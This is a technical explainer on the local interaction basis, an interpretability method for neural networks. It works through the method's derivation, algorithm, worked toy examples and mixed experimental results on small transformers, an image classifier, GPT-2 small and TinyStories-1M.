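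These predictions apply directly only at the lowest possible loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered network and the original. This loss is zero at the original parameters, and any other parameters with zero loss must give the same outputs as the original network on all the training data. They also keep ε at a finite size so that very small differences count as noise, but how to choose that size is an open problem.

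Evidence for singular learning theory in language models is limited. Barez and colleagues report that estimates of the learning coefficient change at recognisable stages of a transformer's training, but researchers have matched these changes to known events only afterwards. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, point out that nobody had compared the theory's estimates with findings from mechanistic interpretability in pretrained language models.

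### The link to sparse interactions

Two directions in adjacent layers interact if changing the activation along one changes the activation along the other. When interactions are sparse, each feature affects only a few features in the next layer, which makes the computation easier to follow. The intuition behind the local interaction basis (LIB) is that parameters with no effect add interactions that don't matter, so a representation that ignores these parameters should have fewer interactions.

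Bushnaq and colleagues prove part of this claim for fully connected ReLU networks. If some activations are linear combinations of others, the next layer can compute the same outputs using only the others. In the example with weights a, b and c, choosing t = c changes them to a + c, b + c and 0, which disconnects the neuron from the third activation. Changing the basis within a group of neurons that are active on the same inputs also removes interactions. Each degree of freedom from these two sources removes at least one interaction on the training data. There is no corresponding proof for dependent gradients.

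| Source of degeneracy | Proof that removing it makes interactions sparser | Does the interaction basis remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly dependent activations | Yes | Yes |
| Linearly dependent gradients | No | Yes |
| ReLU neurons active on the same inputs | Yes | No |

The proof and the basis therefore overlap only on dependent activations. The proof also constructs a different representation, which is hard to extend to real networks, where dependencies hold only approximately.

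Modularity gives a separate reason to expect sparse interactions. A direction in parameter space is free if moving along it leaves the loss unchanged. If a network consists of modules that don't affect each other, moving along a free direction in one module never removes a free direction in another. Otherwise, free directions can interfere. With the loss w1²w2², for example, either parameter can move away from zero alone, but the loss rises if both do, so the two free directions count as only one degree of freedom. Other things being equal, modular networks should therefore be more degenerate, and training should favour them. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that this argument leaves out the parameters connecting the modules, and that real networks may have few modular solutions with low loss.

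The interaction basis is conjectured to make a real network more interpretable, and the LIB paper tested this conjecture.

### From parameters to activation directions

The derivation starts with the weight connecting activation j to neuron i. By the chain rule, the derivative of an output with respect to this weight is activation j times the output's derivative with respect to neuron i's input. Near the original parameters, the behavioral loss depends on averages of products of two such weight derivatives. Each product therefore contains two activations and two derivatives of outputs with respect to neuron inputs.

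Bushnaq and colleagues simplify these averages by treating activations and output derivatives as statistically independent, which lets them average each separately, and by ignoring joint effects of weights in different layers. They call these assumptions strong, though Martens and Grosse had earlier used the same approximations to speed up training. Under these assumptions, the free directions in a layer's weights depend on only two matrices, one for the activations and one for the derivatives.

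The independence assumption can fail, as it does in the gated version of the small network. The first neuron there has a nonzero derivative only on the 10% of inputs where x1 is largest. For the weight from x1 to this neuron, the average of x1² times the squared derivative is about 1.3 if x1 is normally distributed. Multiplying the separate averages of the two factors gives 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

To get directions for activations instead of weights, Bushnaq and colleagues extend the derivatives one step further back, through the weight matrix. This gives the sensitivity matrix M of the layer's own activations. They look for a basis in which both M and the activation covariance C are diagonal. In such a basis, the features are uncorrelated, and their effects on later values are perpendicular on average over inputs.

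A rotation can make one symmetric matrix diagonal, but usually not two at once. Whitening solves this by turning the covariance into the identity matrix, which stays the same under any rotation. One can then rotate to the eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix without making the features correlated again.

### The algorithm

Bushnaq and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that works backwards through the chosen layers. At the last layer, it only subtracts the mean activation and rotates to the principal components. It does not whiten them, so an output direction that hardly varies does not count as much as one that varies widely. For each earlier layer, the steps are:

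1. Subtract the mean activation μ.
2. Rotate to the principal components.
3. Drop the components whose variance is almost zero (by default, below 10⁻¹⁵).
4. Divide each remaining component by its standard deviation, which whitens the activations.
5. For every input, compute the Jacobian J of the next layer's LIB features with respect to the whitened activations.
6. Average JᵀJ over the inputs to get the sensitivity matrix, and compute its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
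7. Rotate to these eigenvectors, and drop those with eigenvalues near zero.
8. Multiply each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The LIB features x̂ of an activation x are therefore

x̂ = Λ^½ V D^(−½) U (x − μ).

The factors apply from right to left. U rotates the activations to the principal components, and D is the diagonal matrix of their variances. V rotates to the eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. A later formula in the LIB paper prints Λ^½ and V in the opposite order, which does not match these steps. The implementation treats biases as weights from an extra activation that always equals one, and leaves this activation out of the second rotation.

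Steps 5 to 7 are equivalent to stacking the Jacobians of all the inputs into one tall matrix and taking its right singular vectors. Each whitened coordinate has variance one, so after step 8 a feature's variance equals its eigenvalue. As a result, the features that vary most are the ones the next layer responds to most.

This scaling also passes information about importance backwards. Suppose a final layer outputs the third neuron minus the second, which equals x1. In the layer with three neurons, the algorithm keeps only one feature, x1. One layer earlier, the derivative of that feature with respect to x2 is zero, so the algorithm drops x2, even though two of the three neurons respond to it. Similarly, a transformer's residual stream copies every direction to the next layer, but the algorithm keeps a direction only if LIB features in later layers respond to it.

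The algorithm drops a direction only if its effect is close to zero across the whole dataset. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) instead looks for parts of the parameters that a network needs on only some inputs.

### The small network in the local interaction basis

The ungated small network is simple enough to calculate by hand if its three neurons form the last layer. The activations have mean zero and C = diag(4, 1), so they already lie along their principal components. Whitening divides x1 by 2, which means that a one-unit step in the whitened coordinate is a two-unit step in x1. The rows of the Jacobian change from (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and the sensitivity matrix becomes

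[[8, 2], [2, 2]].

Rotating the last layer to its own principal components doesn't change this matrix. Its eigenvalues are 5 + √13 and 5 − √13, which give two features:

| | Top feature | Other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 8.61 | 1.39 |
| Read direction | (1.40, 0.85), at 31° | (−0.17, 1.13), at 99° |
| Write direction | (0.65, 0.10), at 9° | (−0.49, 0.81), at 121° |
| Value for the activation (3, 1) | 5.06 | 0.62 |

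The top principal component lies at 0 degrees from the x1 axis, and the top singular vector of W lies at 45 degrees. LIB's top read direction falls between them because LIB measures the response per typical movement instead of per unit.

PCA's top feature, x1, accounts for 80% of the three neurons' total variance. The weight SVD's top feature, x1 + x2, accounts for 84%. LIB's top feature accounts for 86%, the most that any single linear function of the activations can achieve here.

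The read and write directions differ because whitening stretches the space unevenly. In whitened coordinates, the top eigenvector v lies at about 17 degrees and is both the read and the write direction. Reading the feature from the original activations requires halving the x1 entry of v, which turns the direction towards the x2 axis, to 31 degrees. Writing the feature requires doubling the x1 entry, which turns it towards the x1 axis, to 9 degrees.

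In general, the read direction is proportional to C^(−½)v and the write direction to C^½v, provided that C has an inverse. It follows that the read directions are the eigenvectors of MC and the write directions are the eigenvectors of CM, where M is the sensitivity matrix in the original units. In the example,

MC = [[8, 1], [4, 2]] and CM = [[8, 4], [1, 2]].

The write direction is also proportional to C times the read direction. Each entry of this product is the covariance of one activation with the feature's value, so the write direction shows how the activations typically change when the feature's value rises. Adding the read direction to the activations would also change the other feature, because the two read directions are not perpendicular.

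Bushnaq and colleagues prove that in a network without nonlinear functions, each LIB feature connects to exactly one feature in the next layer and passes on its value unchanged. In the example, the activation (3, 1) gives the three neurons (3, 1, 4), and the value of their top principal component is 5.06, the same as the value of the top LIB feature one layer earlier. The features in every layer of such a network are the principal components of its final activations, traced backwards, so they are only as interpretable as those components.

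### Local and global versions

The derivation from parameters leads to a slightly different basis, the global interaction basis. In step 5, it uses the Jacobian of the final layer's features, whereas LIB uses the Jacobian of the next layer's features. The two bases agree on linear networks but can differ on others.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer responds to x1 on only half of the inputs, and the final layer responds to that neuron only on the other half. A small change in x1 then never affects the final layer, so the global version drops x1. The local version, LIB, keeps x1 because it averages the neuron's importance over all inputs before measuring the neuron's response to x1. Bushnaq and colleagues still focused on LIB, which requires less computation and gave similar results in their tests.

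### Changes for transformers

In a transformer, the residual stream runs alongside the attention and MLP blocks. The algorithm requires each layer to depend only on the layer before it, so Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite the transformer as a single sequence of layers, without changing what it computes. At each stage, they join the residual stream and the current block's output into one long vector.

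Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream using the variance across its coordinates. Every coordinate affects that variance, and the variance affects every coordinate of the result, so each feature would appear to interact with all the others. To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues split the operation into two layers. The first computes the variance and adds it to the vector as a separate feature, and the second uses it to rescale the other features. They leave the variance feature out of the LIB transformation so that it never mixes with the others.

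The Jacobians of a transformer take a lot of computation because attention lets an activation at one token position affect features at many later positions. Computing the sensitivity matrix exactly would require differentiating every feature at every position separately. To estimate it, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply a feature's value at each position by a random sign, +1 or −1, add up the results, and differentiate the sum once.

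This works because the sensitivity matrix depends only on sums of squares and products of the derivatives, not on each derivative separately. For example, suppose an activation affects a feature at two positions, with derivatives 3 and 1. The exact sum of squares is 10. If the random signs agree, the estimate is (3 + 1)² = 16, and if they differ, it is (3 − 1)² = 4. The two cases are equally likely, so the estimate averages 10, the exact value.

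The method is exact for MLPs because an MLP processes each position separately. For attention, Bushnaq and colleagues found that using one set of signs per text usually added less error than the limited size of the dataset did. With a fixed amount of computation, adding new texts is better than drawing more signs for the same text. They also tried random signs for the sum over features, but the errors were large, so they differentiated each feature separately.

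Even with this shortcut, computing the Jacobians limits how much data the method can use. For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the principal components from about 51 million tokens, but the Jacobians from only 512,000. The Jacobian step took around 24 hours of computing time on A100 GPUs.

### Why the pooled directions are a guess

For a single input, the Jacobian is one matrix, and its SVD gives the sparsest possible interactions. Rotating both layers to its singular vectors makes each direction affect at most one direction in the next layer. But a nonlinear network's Jacobian differs between inputs, and in general no single basis does this for all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues call their pooled SVD a guess at the best basis for the full dataset, and say they have not proved that it always gives the sparsest interactions. Their code library, *rib (LIB)*, includes four formulas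 for the basis and labels the Jacobian version "Most up-to-date and possibly correct". An older formula had known counterexamples.

The pooled directions are not always the sparsest. One example is the network from Tansley and colleagues that adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons, one for x1 and one for x2. If x1 and x2 are independent, have equal variances, and are each positive on half the inputs, then the layer with the two neurons has one LIB feature, the sum of their outputs, and LIB's directions in the layer before it lie at 45 and −45 degrees to the x1 axis.

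On half the inputs, only one neuron is active, and the sum responds to one of the original axes but to both LIB directions. On a quarter of the inputs, both neurons are active, and the sum responds to both axes but to only one LIB direction. Neither neuron is active on the remaining quarter. The sum therefore responds to an average of 1 direction per input in the original basis and 1.25 in LIB.

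## What the local interaction basis found in toy and language models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on a small transformer that does arithmetic, a small image classifier and two language models. They wanted to know whether LIB's features were easier to interpret than principal components and interacted more sparsely. LIB starts from the principal components, so the comparison shows what the Jacobians add.

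### Interaction graphs and edge ablation

To measure how strongly one feature affects another in the next layer, Bushnaq and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method scales all of a layer's features from zero up to their actual values and averages the derivative along the way. If f is the list of feature values and F computes the next layer's features from it, the influence of feature j on feature i is

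A_ij = f_j · ∫₀¹ ∂F_i/∂f_j (αf) dα.

Suppose a feature has the value 3 and the next layer squares it to get 9. The derivative at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives 18, twice the true output. Using the average derivative between 0 and 3, which is 3, gives the correct 9. When several features influence a later feature i, their influences add up to its value.

The strength of the interaction is the root mean square of A_ij over the dataset, so positive and negative influences do not cancel. These strengths are the edges of an interaction graph whose nodes are the features.

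In the ungated small network, PCA gives two features in the first layer, x1 and x2, and two in the layer of three neurons. All four possible edges between these layers' features are present, with strengths of 2.81, 1.13, 0.85 and 0.34. LIB's graph has only the two one-to-one edges expected in a linear network, with strengths of 2.93 and 1.18.

A nonlinear network has many weak edges, so Bushnaq and colleagues measured how sparse the interactions in a basis were by counting the edges the network needed. They removed edges starting with the weakest and searched for the smallest number that kept performance above a threshold. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, they computed the next layer with feature j set to zero and kept only the resulting value of feature i. They took the next layer's other features from an ordinary run and passed the combination through the rest of the network.

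Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this test. The combined activations may be unlike any that a real input produces, and an edge's strength may be a poor guide to its importance. The second weakness may favour LIB, which scales each feature by its effect on later layers, whereas the PCA features in their modular addition graphs all have variance one. If we scale the PCA features in the small network's second layer to variance one, the edges of 0.85 and 0.34 both become 0.29, even though removing the first causes about six times as much squared error in the three neurons. If the ablation tests used the same scaling, part of LIB's advantage could come from ordering edges better and not from its directions.

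They also searched the graphs for modules, which are groups of features that interact mainly with each other. Under the theory behind LIB, these should be groups that can be disconnected by removing few nodes, but finding such groups takes too much computation. They instead used the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with more edge weight inside them than expected by chance, and weighted each edge by the logarithm of its strength.

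### Modular addition

The first model adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113. It is a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and no layer normalisation. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five copies from different random seeds on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and computed both bases from the same sums. All five copies answered every remaining sum correctly.

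Earlier work had shown that transformers tend to solve this task by representing the numbers x and y as waves, such as cos(2πk(x + y)/113), for a few frequencies k, and combining the waves to find the answer. A Fourier transform splits any feature's values into such waves, so the researchers could compare features with a known algorithm instead of judging lists of examples.

Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for features that vary but don't affect anything later in the network. Just before the unembedding, PCA had many such features and LIB had none. They consider this failure of PCA somewhat trivial, because one could run PCA after the unembedding matrix instead. That simple fix isn't available in the middle of the network, between attention and the MLP. At that point, they examined the first 25 features of each basis for all five seeds and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing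 ones. They report 14 for PCA (though their list names 15) and 3 for LIB.

The count is rough, and six of PCA's irrelevant features came from one seed. LIB also ranks features by their effect on the next layer, so few of its first 25 should be irrelevant. Still, the result shows that a trained network can have directions that vary noticeably but that later layers do not use. None of PCA's first 15 features was irrelevant, so the directions with the most variance did matter.

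The next test was whether each feature represents a single frequency. The table shows the total number of features, from the top ten in each layer, for which one wave explained over 90% of the variance.

| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

LIB has a higher total than PCA only because of seed 4. On the other four seeds, the two bases tie three times and PCA is slightly ahead once. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB's features are not clearly more interpretable by this measure.

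LIB's interactions were sparser than PCA's across the attention layer, where LIB needed fewer edges to keep accuracy above 99.9% in all five seeds. Across the MLP, it needed fewer edges in three seeds and more in two. LIB also needed slightly fewer features, but the number varied a lot between seeds.

In this shallow network, the global interaction basis, which uses derivatives of the final layer instead of the next one, gave almost the same result as LIB. For seed 0, it needed 131 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP, compared with 133 and 82 for LIB.

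The main published interaction graph looks much clearer than these results suggest. Its modules mostly separate the network's three most important frequencies, 36, 38 and 49. Bushnaq and colleagues state that they chose this network because it was the simplest of the five, and they changed a default setting of the Leiden algorithm for this graph. The other networks gave less distinct modules, and the researchers concluded that their search for modules was unreliable.

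### Animals and vehicles

The second toy model is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons each, which classifies the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as "dog" and "truck". The five trained copies reached 46.6% to 48.4% accuracy, compared with 41% for a simple linear classifier on the pixels and 87% for a basic convolutional network. Bushnaq and colleagues expected such a weak model to rely on crude cues such as hue and brightness.

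LIB succeeded most clearly on this model. The researchers removed as many edges as they could while keeping accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers and for every seed. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough.

A path of strong edges ran through the graph from the pixels to the outputs, and the features on it all helped to distinguish animals from vehicles. The researchers measured how well using AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random animal a higher score than a random vehicle. AUROC is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect sorting. The model's output probabilities, added up over the animal classes and the vehicle classes, scored 0.946. The single LIB direction in the final layer scored 0.932.

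PCA spread the animal–vehicle distinction over several directions. LIB's final layer consists of principal components by definition, so LIB can differ from PCA only in earlier layers. The distinction probably enters LIB at the final layer, as a direction along which the outputs vary widely, and the algorithm then traces it back to the pixels. PCA treats each layer separately, so a distinction's importance at the output doesn't affect whether PCA isolates it in a hidden layer.

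The animal–vehicle label explained only 54% of the variance along the direction. The rest could be noise, or it could mean that the direction has a second function. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the direction's value for each image with the average for the image's true group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, whereas it should have fallen if the direction had a second function.

The intervention gives the model part of the correct answer, so some improvement is unsurprising, but the size of the improvement fits the interpretation well. The model sorts 88.2% of images into the correct group. If it never confused the groups and was equally accurate within each one, its overall accuracy would rise from 47.6% to about 54% (47.6% divided by 0.882). The direction therefore passes the causal test of interpretability. Bushnaq and colleagues did not report the same intervention on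 PCA's directions.

### GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

The language models were GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, and TinyStories-1M, with 8 layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. TinyStories-1M has about a million parameters and generates simple stories.

In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret the first four LIB directions, which track a token's position in the text. Position explained about 97% of the variance in these four directions. The first direction separates the first token from all the others, and the second rises steadily with position. The third and fourth rise and fall in waves as position increases, and together with the second they form a helix that others had noticed in this model. Plots of these directions against position looked similar in most layers.

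The other directions were much harder to interpret. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, as in "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also to tokens that did not fit. Another had its highest values mostly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, and its lowest values on the token "cos". These patterns did not explain the texts that gave it middling values, so the name its top examples suggest fails the test of predicting the direction's value across its whole range.

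The researchers also showed three randomly selected directions. Two had no clear interpretation, and the third had low values on words related to watching but no theme elsewhere in its range. The PCA directions gave very similar results, including the ones for position, so the second rotation did not make the features easier to interpret. These are the researchers' judgements, as they did not score the two bases with a formal measure. They also found SAE features subjectively more interpretable than LIB's.

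The interaction graph for GPT-2 small was mostly too dense to interpret, and the search for modules found none. The clearest patterns again concerned position. The first two position features had strong edges to most outputs of the attention block, which makes sense because attention often depends on where tokens are. The feature for the first token also had the largest effect on the variance used in layer normalisation, because GPT-2's activations are unusually large at the first position.

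For the sparsity test, the researchers removed edges until the model's loss had risen by 0.1. This is a fairly large increase, equivalent to giving the correct next token about 10% less probability on (geometric) average, but they chose the threshold only to compare the bases. They could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in both bases. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in some early attention layers and most MLP layers, but the differences were small and noisy. Apollo Research, where much of the team worked, was blunter in a forum summary, which reports no increase in sparsity for GPT-2 small.

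Removing 95% of the edges also leaves a large graph. Two layers with 768 features each have about 590,000 possible edges between them, so almost 30,000 would remain.

On TinyStories-1M, LIB gave sparser graphs than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. Results were mixed for the normalisation layers in both models, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider these layers less important because their graphs are very sparse in either basis. Even for TinyStories-1M, the forum summary describes the overall gain as slight and reports no modules or interpretable features.

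### Possible reasons for the failure

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that superposition is the main reason, because LIB cannot find more features than a layer has dimensions. The toy results fit this explanation, since the arithmetic network has 128 dimensions and uses only a few frequencies, with up to two features each.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides some indirect support. It describes pairs of SAEs, one for a component's inputs and one for its outputs, trained to favour a sparse Jacobian between the two sets of features. The resulting Jacobians were much sparser than those of standard SAEs, and sparser in trained language models than in randomly initialised ones. So language models can have sparse interactions when the dictionaries contain more directions than the activations have dimensions. However, the paper compared these SAEs with standard SAEs, not with LIB, so it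 doesn't show how much of the improvement over a basis like LIB would come from the extra directions and how much from training for sparsity.

The amount of data may also have mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues computed the Jacobians for TinyStories-1M on about 10 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many as for GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small's sensitivity matrix also has about 140 times as many distinct entries, because it covers 768 dimensions rather than 64, so its estimation errors could have been much larger. The researchers say that either the smaller size of TinyStories-1M or its larger dataset could explain why LIB did better there.

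They did not repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data because they did not think the likely improvement would be enough. They argue that even if the share of removable edges rose from about 80% to 90%, LIB would not make a new kind of analysis possible. The lack of data does not easily explain why the features of TinyStories-1M were not interpretable, but it is a more plausible explanation for the weak sparsity results on GPT-2 small.

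In the forum discussion, a reader suggested that saturated softmaxes might be the cause. If an attention head gives one token a score of 10 and another a score of 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005. Small changes in the scores then have almost no effect, so the derivative is close to zero. But a large enough change would switch the head's attention to the other token. LIB could therefore miss directions that control where a head attends.

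One of the researchers doubted this, because evaluating gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given qualitatively similar results. If the baseline is zero, all scores are equal at the start of the path, so the softmax is not saturated there and some of the missing gradient should appear. The researcher also pointed out that a saturated softmax does make a network insensitive to small changes. Two features that always interact through a saturated softmax can exchange at most one bit of information, though that bit may be very important. The reply weakens the reader's explanation but includes no numbers, so it is hard to tell how large a change would have counted as a different result.

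The features may also not form any single basis or dictionary, even a large one. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives the example of a hypothetical model that represents 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model read the direction for "elephant", while others read the direction for "size". The activation equals the sum of the animal features and also the sum of the attribute features, so adding both sets together would count everything twice. The parts that read attributes appear to have a thousand connections if the layer is described by animals, and the parts that read animals appear to have fifty if it is described by attributes.

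A commenter objected that the attributes are the true units in this example, because the model cannot represent an elephant without them. Bushnaq replied that a graph drawn in terms of attributes would still hide the parts of the model that respond to particular animals. On this view, dense interactions in LIB would mean only that the network's computations don't all use the same directions, and the computations themselves could still be sparse. The example is hypothetical, but Bushnaq expects such cases to be common in language models.

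The LIB experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The toy and language models probably differ in how much superposition they have, but they also differ in size, normalisation, training data and how much researchers knew beforehand about the right answer. GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M differ in both size and the amount of data used to compute the basis. Running LIB on GPT-2 small with far more data would test whether the amount of data matters, and running it on a toy network with a known amount of superposition would test whether superposition does. No other group appears to have published a replication.

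Bushnaq also proposed a way to combine LIB with SAEs, in a list of project ideas that Apollo Research published in July 2024. A standard SAE's reconstruction error gives activation errors of the same size equal weight, even if one hardly affects the model's output. Transforming the activations with the interaction basis first would give more weight to errors along important directions. The SAE could still learn more directions than the layer has dimensions. The list includes no results for this idea.

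### From activations to weights

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a later post from Apollo Research, kept LIB's premise that activations alone do not reveal which features a model uses. It mentions joint PCA of activations and gradients as a way to add information about the computation, but expresses doubt that any published method handles all its counterexamples. Four of LIB's authors then helped develop the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights and uses as few as possible on each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made this approach easier to scale in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extended it from toy models to a whole small language model.

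## How the bases depend on inputs and on units

These bases can depend on which inputs are run through the network and on the units used to measure the activations. LIB directions change with the inputs but barely with the units. Weight singular vectors need no inputs, so only the choice of units affects them.

### Changing the inputs

Bases built from Jacobians depend on the inputs at which the analyst takes the derivatives, as the ReLU gate in the small network showed. LIB also depends on the activation covariance C.

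In the ungated small network, the sensitivity matrix M is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] for any inputs, so the inputs affect LIB's basis only through the covariance matrix C. When the activations have variances of 4 and 1, LIB's top read direction, the leading eigenvector of MC, lies at about 31 degrees to the x1 axis. If a different set of inputs gives both activations a variance of 1, C is the identity matrix and MC equals M. The top read direction then moves to 45 degrees, the same angle as W's top singular vector, even though the weights haven't changed.

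For uncorrelated activations, the angle depends only on s, the variance of x1 divided by that of x2. The top read direction is proportional to

(1, 1 − s + √(s² − s + 1)).

The direction approaches 27 degrees as s grows and 63 degrees as s shrinks towards zero. The weights therefore limit it to a range of 37 degrees, and the inputs determine where in that range it falls.

Correlated activations can also reverse the ranking. If x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the read directions stay at 45 and −45 degrees, but their eigenvalues are 3(1 + ρ) and 1 − ρ. When ρ is below −0.5, the direction at −45 degrees ranks first. When ρ is −1, x1 + x2 is always zero, so the activations never vary along the direction the weights respond to most strongly.

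In a nonlinear network, new inputs change both M and C. In the gated version, lowering the variance of x1 from 4 to 1 also reduces the share of inputs that open the gate from 10% to about 0.5%. LIB's top read direction then moves from 49 to 58 degrees.

The experiments on real networks provide little evidence about this effect. The neutrino study repeated its calculation on events from the same simulation, which tested for chance variation but not for the effect of changing the inputs. The J-lens needed only a few texts, but they all resembled the model's training data. Bushnaq and colleagues computed LIB from one source of text per language model (web pages for GPT-2 small and simple stories for TinyStories-1M), so their results cannot show how far the directions would rotate if other text were used.

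### Changing the units

The definition of a singular vector refers to lengths and right angles, so it presupposes a way of measuring both. Suppose we record x1 in a unit half as large, which doubles all its values, and halve the weights that read it. The rows of the weight matrix become (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the three neurons receive exactly what they received before. But WᵀW becomes

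[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 2]],

and its top eigenvector lies at 73 degrees in the new coordinates. As a read direction, this vector multiplies a doubled x1, so translating it back means doubling its x1 entry. That gives 59 degrees instead of the original 45. As a write direction, it specifies a step in the doubled x1, so translating it back means halving the entry, which gives 81 degrees. The singular vector is the same direction for reading and writing only in the units in which we computed it.

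LIB gives the same answer in both sets of units. In the new units, the variances are 16 and 1, and MC is [[8, 0.5], [8, 2]]. Its eigenvalues are still 5 + √13 and 5 − √13. The top read direction is now at about 50 degrees, and doubling its x1 entry to convert it to the original units returns it to 31 degrees.

The general argument covers any invertible change of coordinates x′ = Ax. The covariance becomes C′ = ACAᵀ. The Jacobian becomes JA⁻¹, so the sensitivity matrix becomes M′ = A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. Multiplying the two gives

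C′M′ = A(CM)A⁻¹.

If w is an eigenvector of CM, then Aw is an eigenvector of C′M′ with the same eigenvalue. Aw is the step w written in the new coordinates, so LIB's write directions describe the same changes in the network. Each read direction r becomes A⁻ᵀr, whose dot product with x′ equals that of r with x. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M alone do not generally carry over in this way, because A⁻ᵀ equals A only if A is a rotation or a reflection.

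By the same algebra, the plain SVD in the coordinates x′ gives the read directions that LIB would give for activations with covariance (AᵀA)⁻¹. In the original units, this covariance is the identity matrix, so the plain SVD treats the activations as if they varied equally in every direction. In the doubled units, it treats x1 as if it had a quarter of the variance of x2. PCA also depends on the units. Dividing x1 by 4 reduces its variance from 4 to 0.25, and PCA then ranks x2 first, with 80% of the variance.

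LIB still depends on the units of the final layer, where Bushnaq and colleagues rotate to the principal components without whitening. Doubling the value of the first of the three neurons changes M to [[5, 1], [1, 2]] and moves LIB's top read direction from 31 to 12 degrees. Whitening the final layer as well would remove this dependence, but in a linear network it would make every nonzero eigenvalue equal to one, so LIB could not rank the corresponding directions. The output scale therefore has to come from outside the procedure. A language model's logits provide one, since doubling them all would change the model's probabilities, but an analysis that stops at a middle layer has no equivalent.

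### Units that the network fixes

Any invertible change of coordinates between an attention head's value and output matrices cancels when the two are multiplied, so it doesn't change the head's function. The singular vectors of the value matrix alone depend on that arbitrary choice of coordinates, but those of the product (the OV matrix) don't, which is a good reason to decompose the product.

The residual stream is more constrained because layer normalisation divides it by its size, and this calculation weights all coordinates equally. Stretching one coordinate would change the divisor and so change the model's outputs. The normalisation therefore supplies a standard measure of length.

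The normalisation layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain before the next weight matrix is applied. Analysts can leave the gains separate or fold them into the matrix by multiplying each column by its corresponding gain. Both choices give the same outputs but different singular vectors. If the gain on x1 is 2 and the stored matrix is the halved one above, its top singular vector lies at 73 degrees. Folding in the gain restores the original W, whose top singular vector lies at 45 degrees. The stored matrix describes directions after the gain, and the folded matrix describes directions before it, where the normalisation has fixed the length. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different singular vectors if they treat the gains differently. LIB's directions correspond in the two cases, because the covariance changes along with the weights.

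Weight decay also pushes each ReLU neuron's activation towards a particular scale. Let a be the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights and b the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by t and dividing the outgoing ones by t changes their total from a + b to t²a + b/t², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. But this scale minimises a penalty on the weights, so a unit step along one neuron may not be comparable with a unit step along another.

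### Gradients and the choice of an inner product

A gradient is a read direction, because its dot product with a small step in the activations gives the change in a later value. Researchers often use it as a write direction too, by moving the activations along it, but the direction of that step depends on the units. For example, the value x1 + x2 has the gradient (1, 1). If the unit of x1 is halved, so that its number doubles, the gradient becomes (0.5, 1), and a step along it is (0.25, 1) in the old units.

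Converting a gradient into a step requires an inner product, which defines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. If the squared length of a step w is wᵀGw, the step that raises a value f fastest per unit of length is proportional to G⁻¹∇f. With the ordinary dot product, G is the identity matrix and the step follows the gradient itself. If G is C⁻¹, the step follows C∇f, which is how LIB turns a read direction into a write direction. J-lens scores are read-outs, so apart from the final normalisation they do not depend on the units, but adding or swapping J-lens vectors does, because these interventions use the vectors as steps.

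Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, examine this problem at a language model's last step. The model turns a text into a final vector λ, and the score of each word y is the dot product of λ with γ(y), the word's row of the unembedding matrix. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the scores the same. The training objective depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it does not determine a unique inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same transformation to place texts and words in one space.

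Park and colleagues then distinguish measuring a concept from changing it. If "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man", the shared direction measures gender, because its dot product with λ determines the relative odds of the words in each pair. This makes it a read direction. Changing only gender requires a write direction, which is a step in λ that shifts those odds without changing the odds of French against English words. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. The write direction for gender must have a positive dot product with gender's read direction and a zero dot product with the read direction of every concept causally separable from gender.

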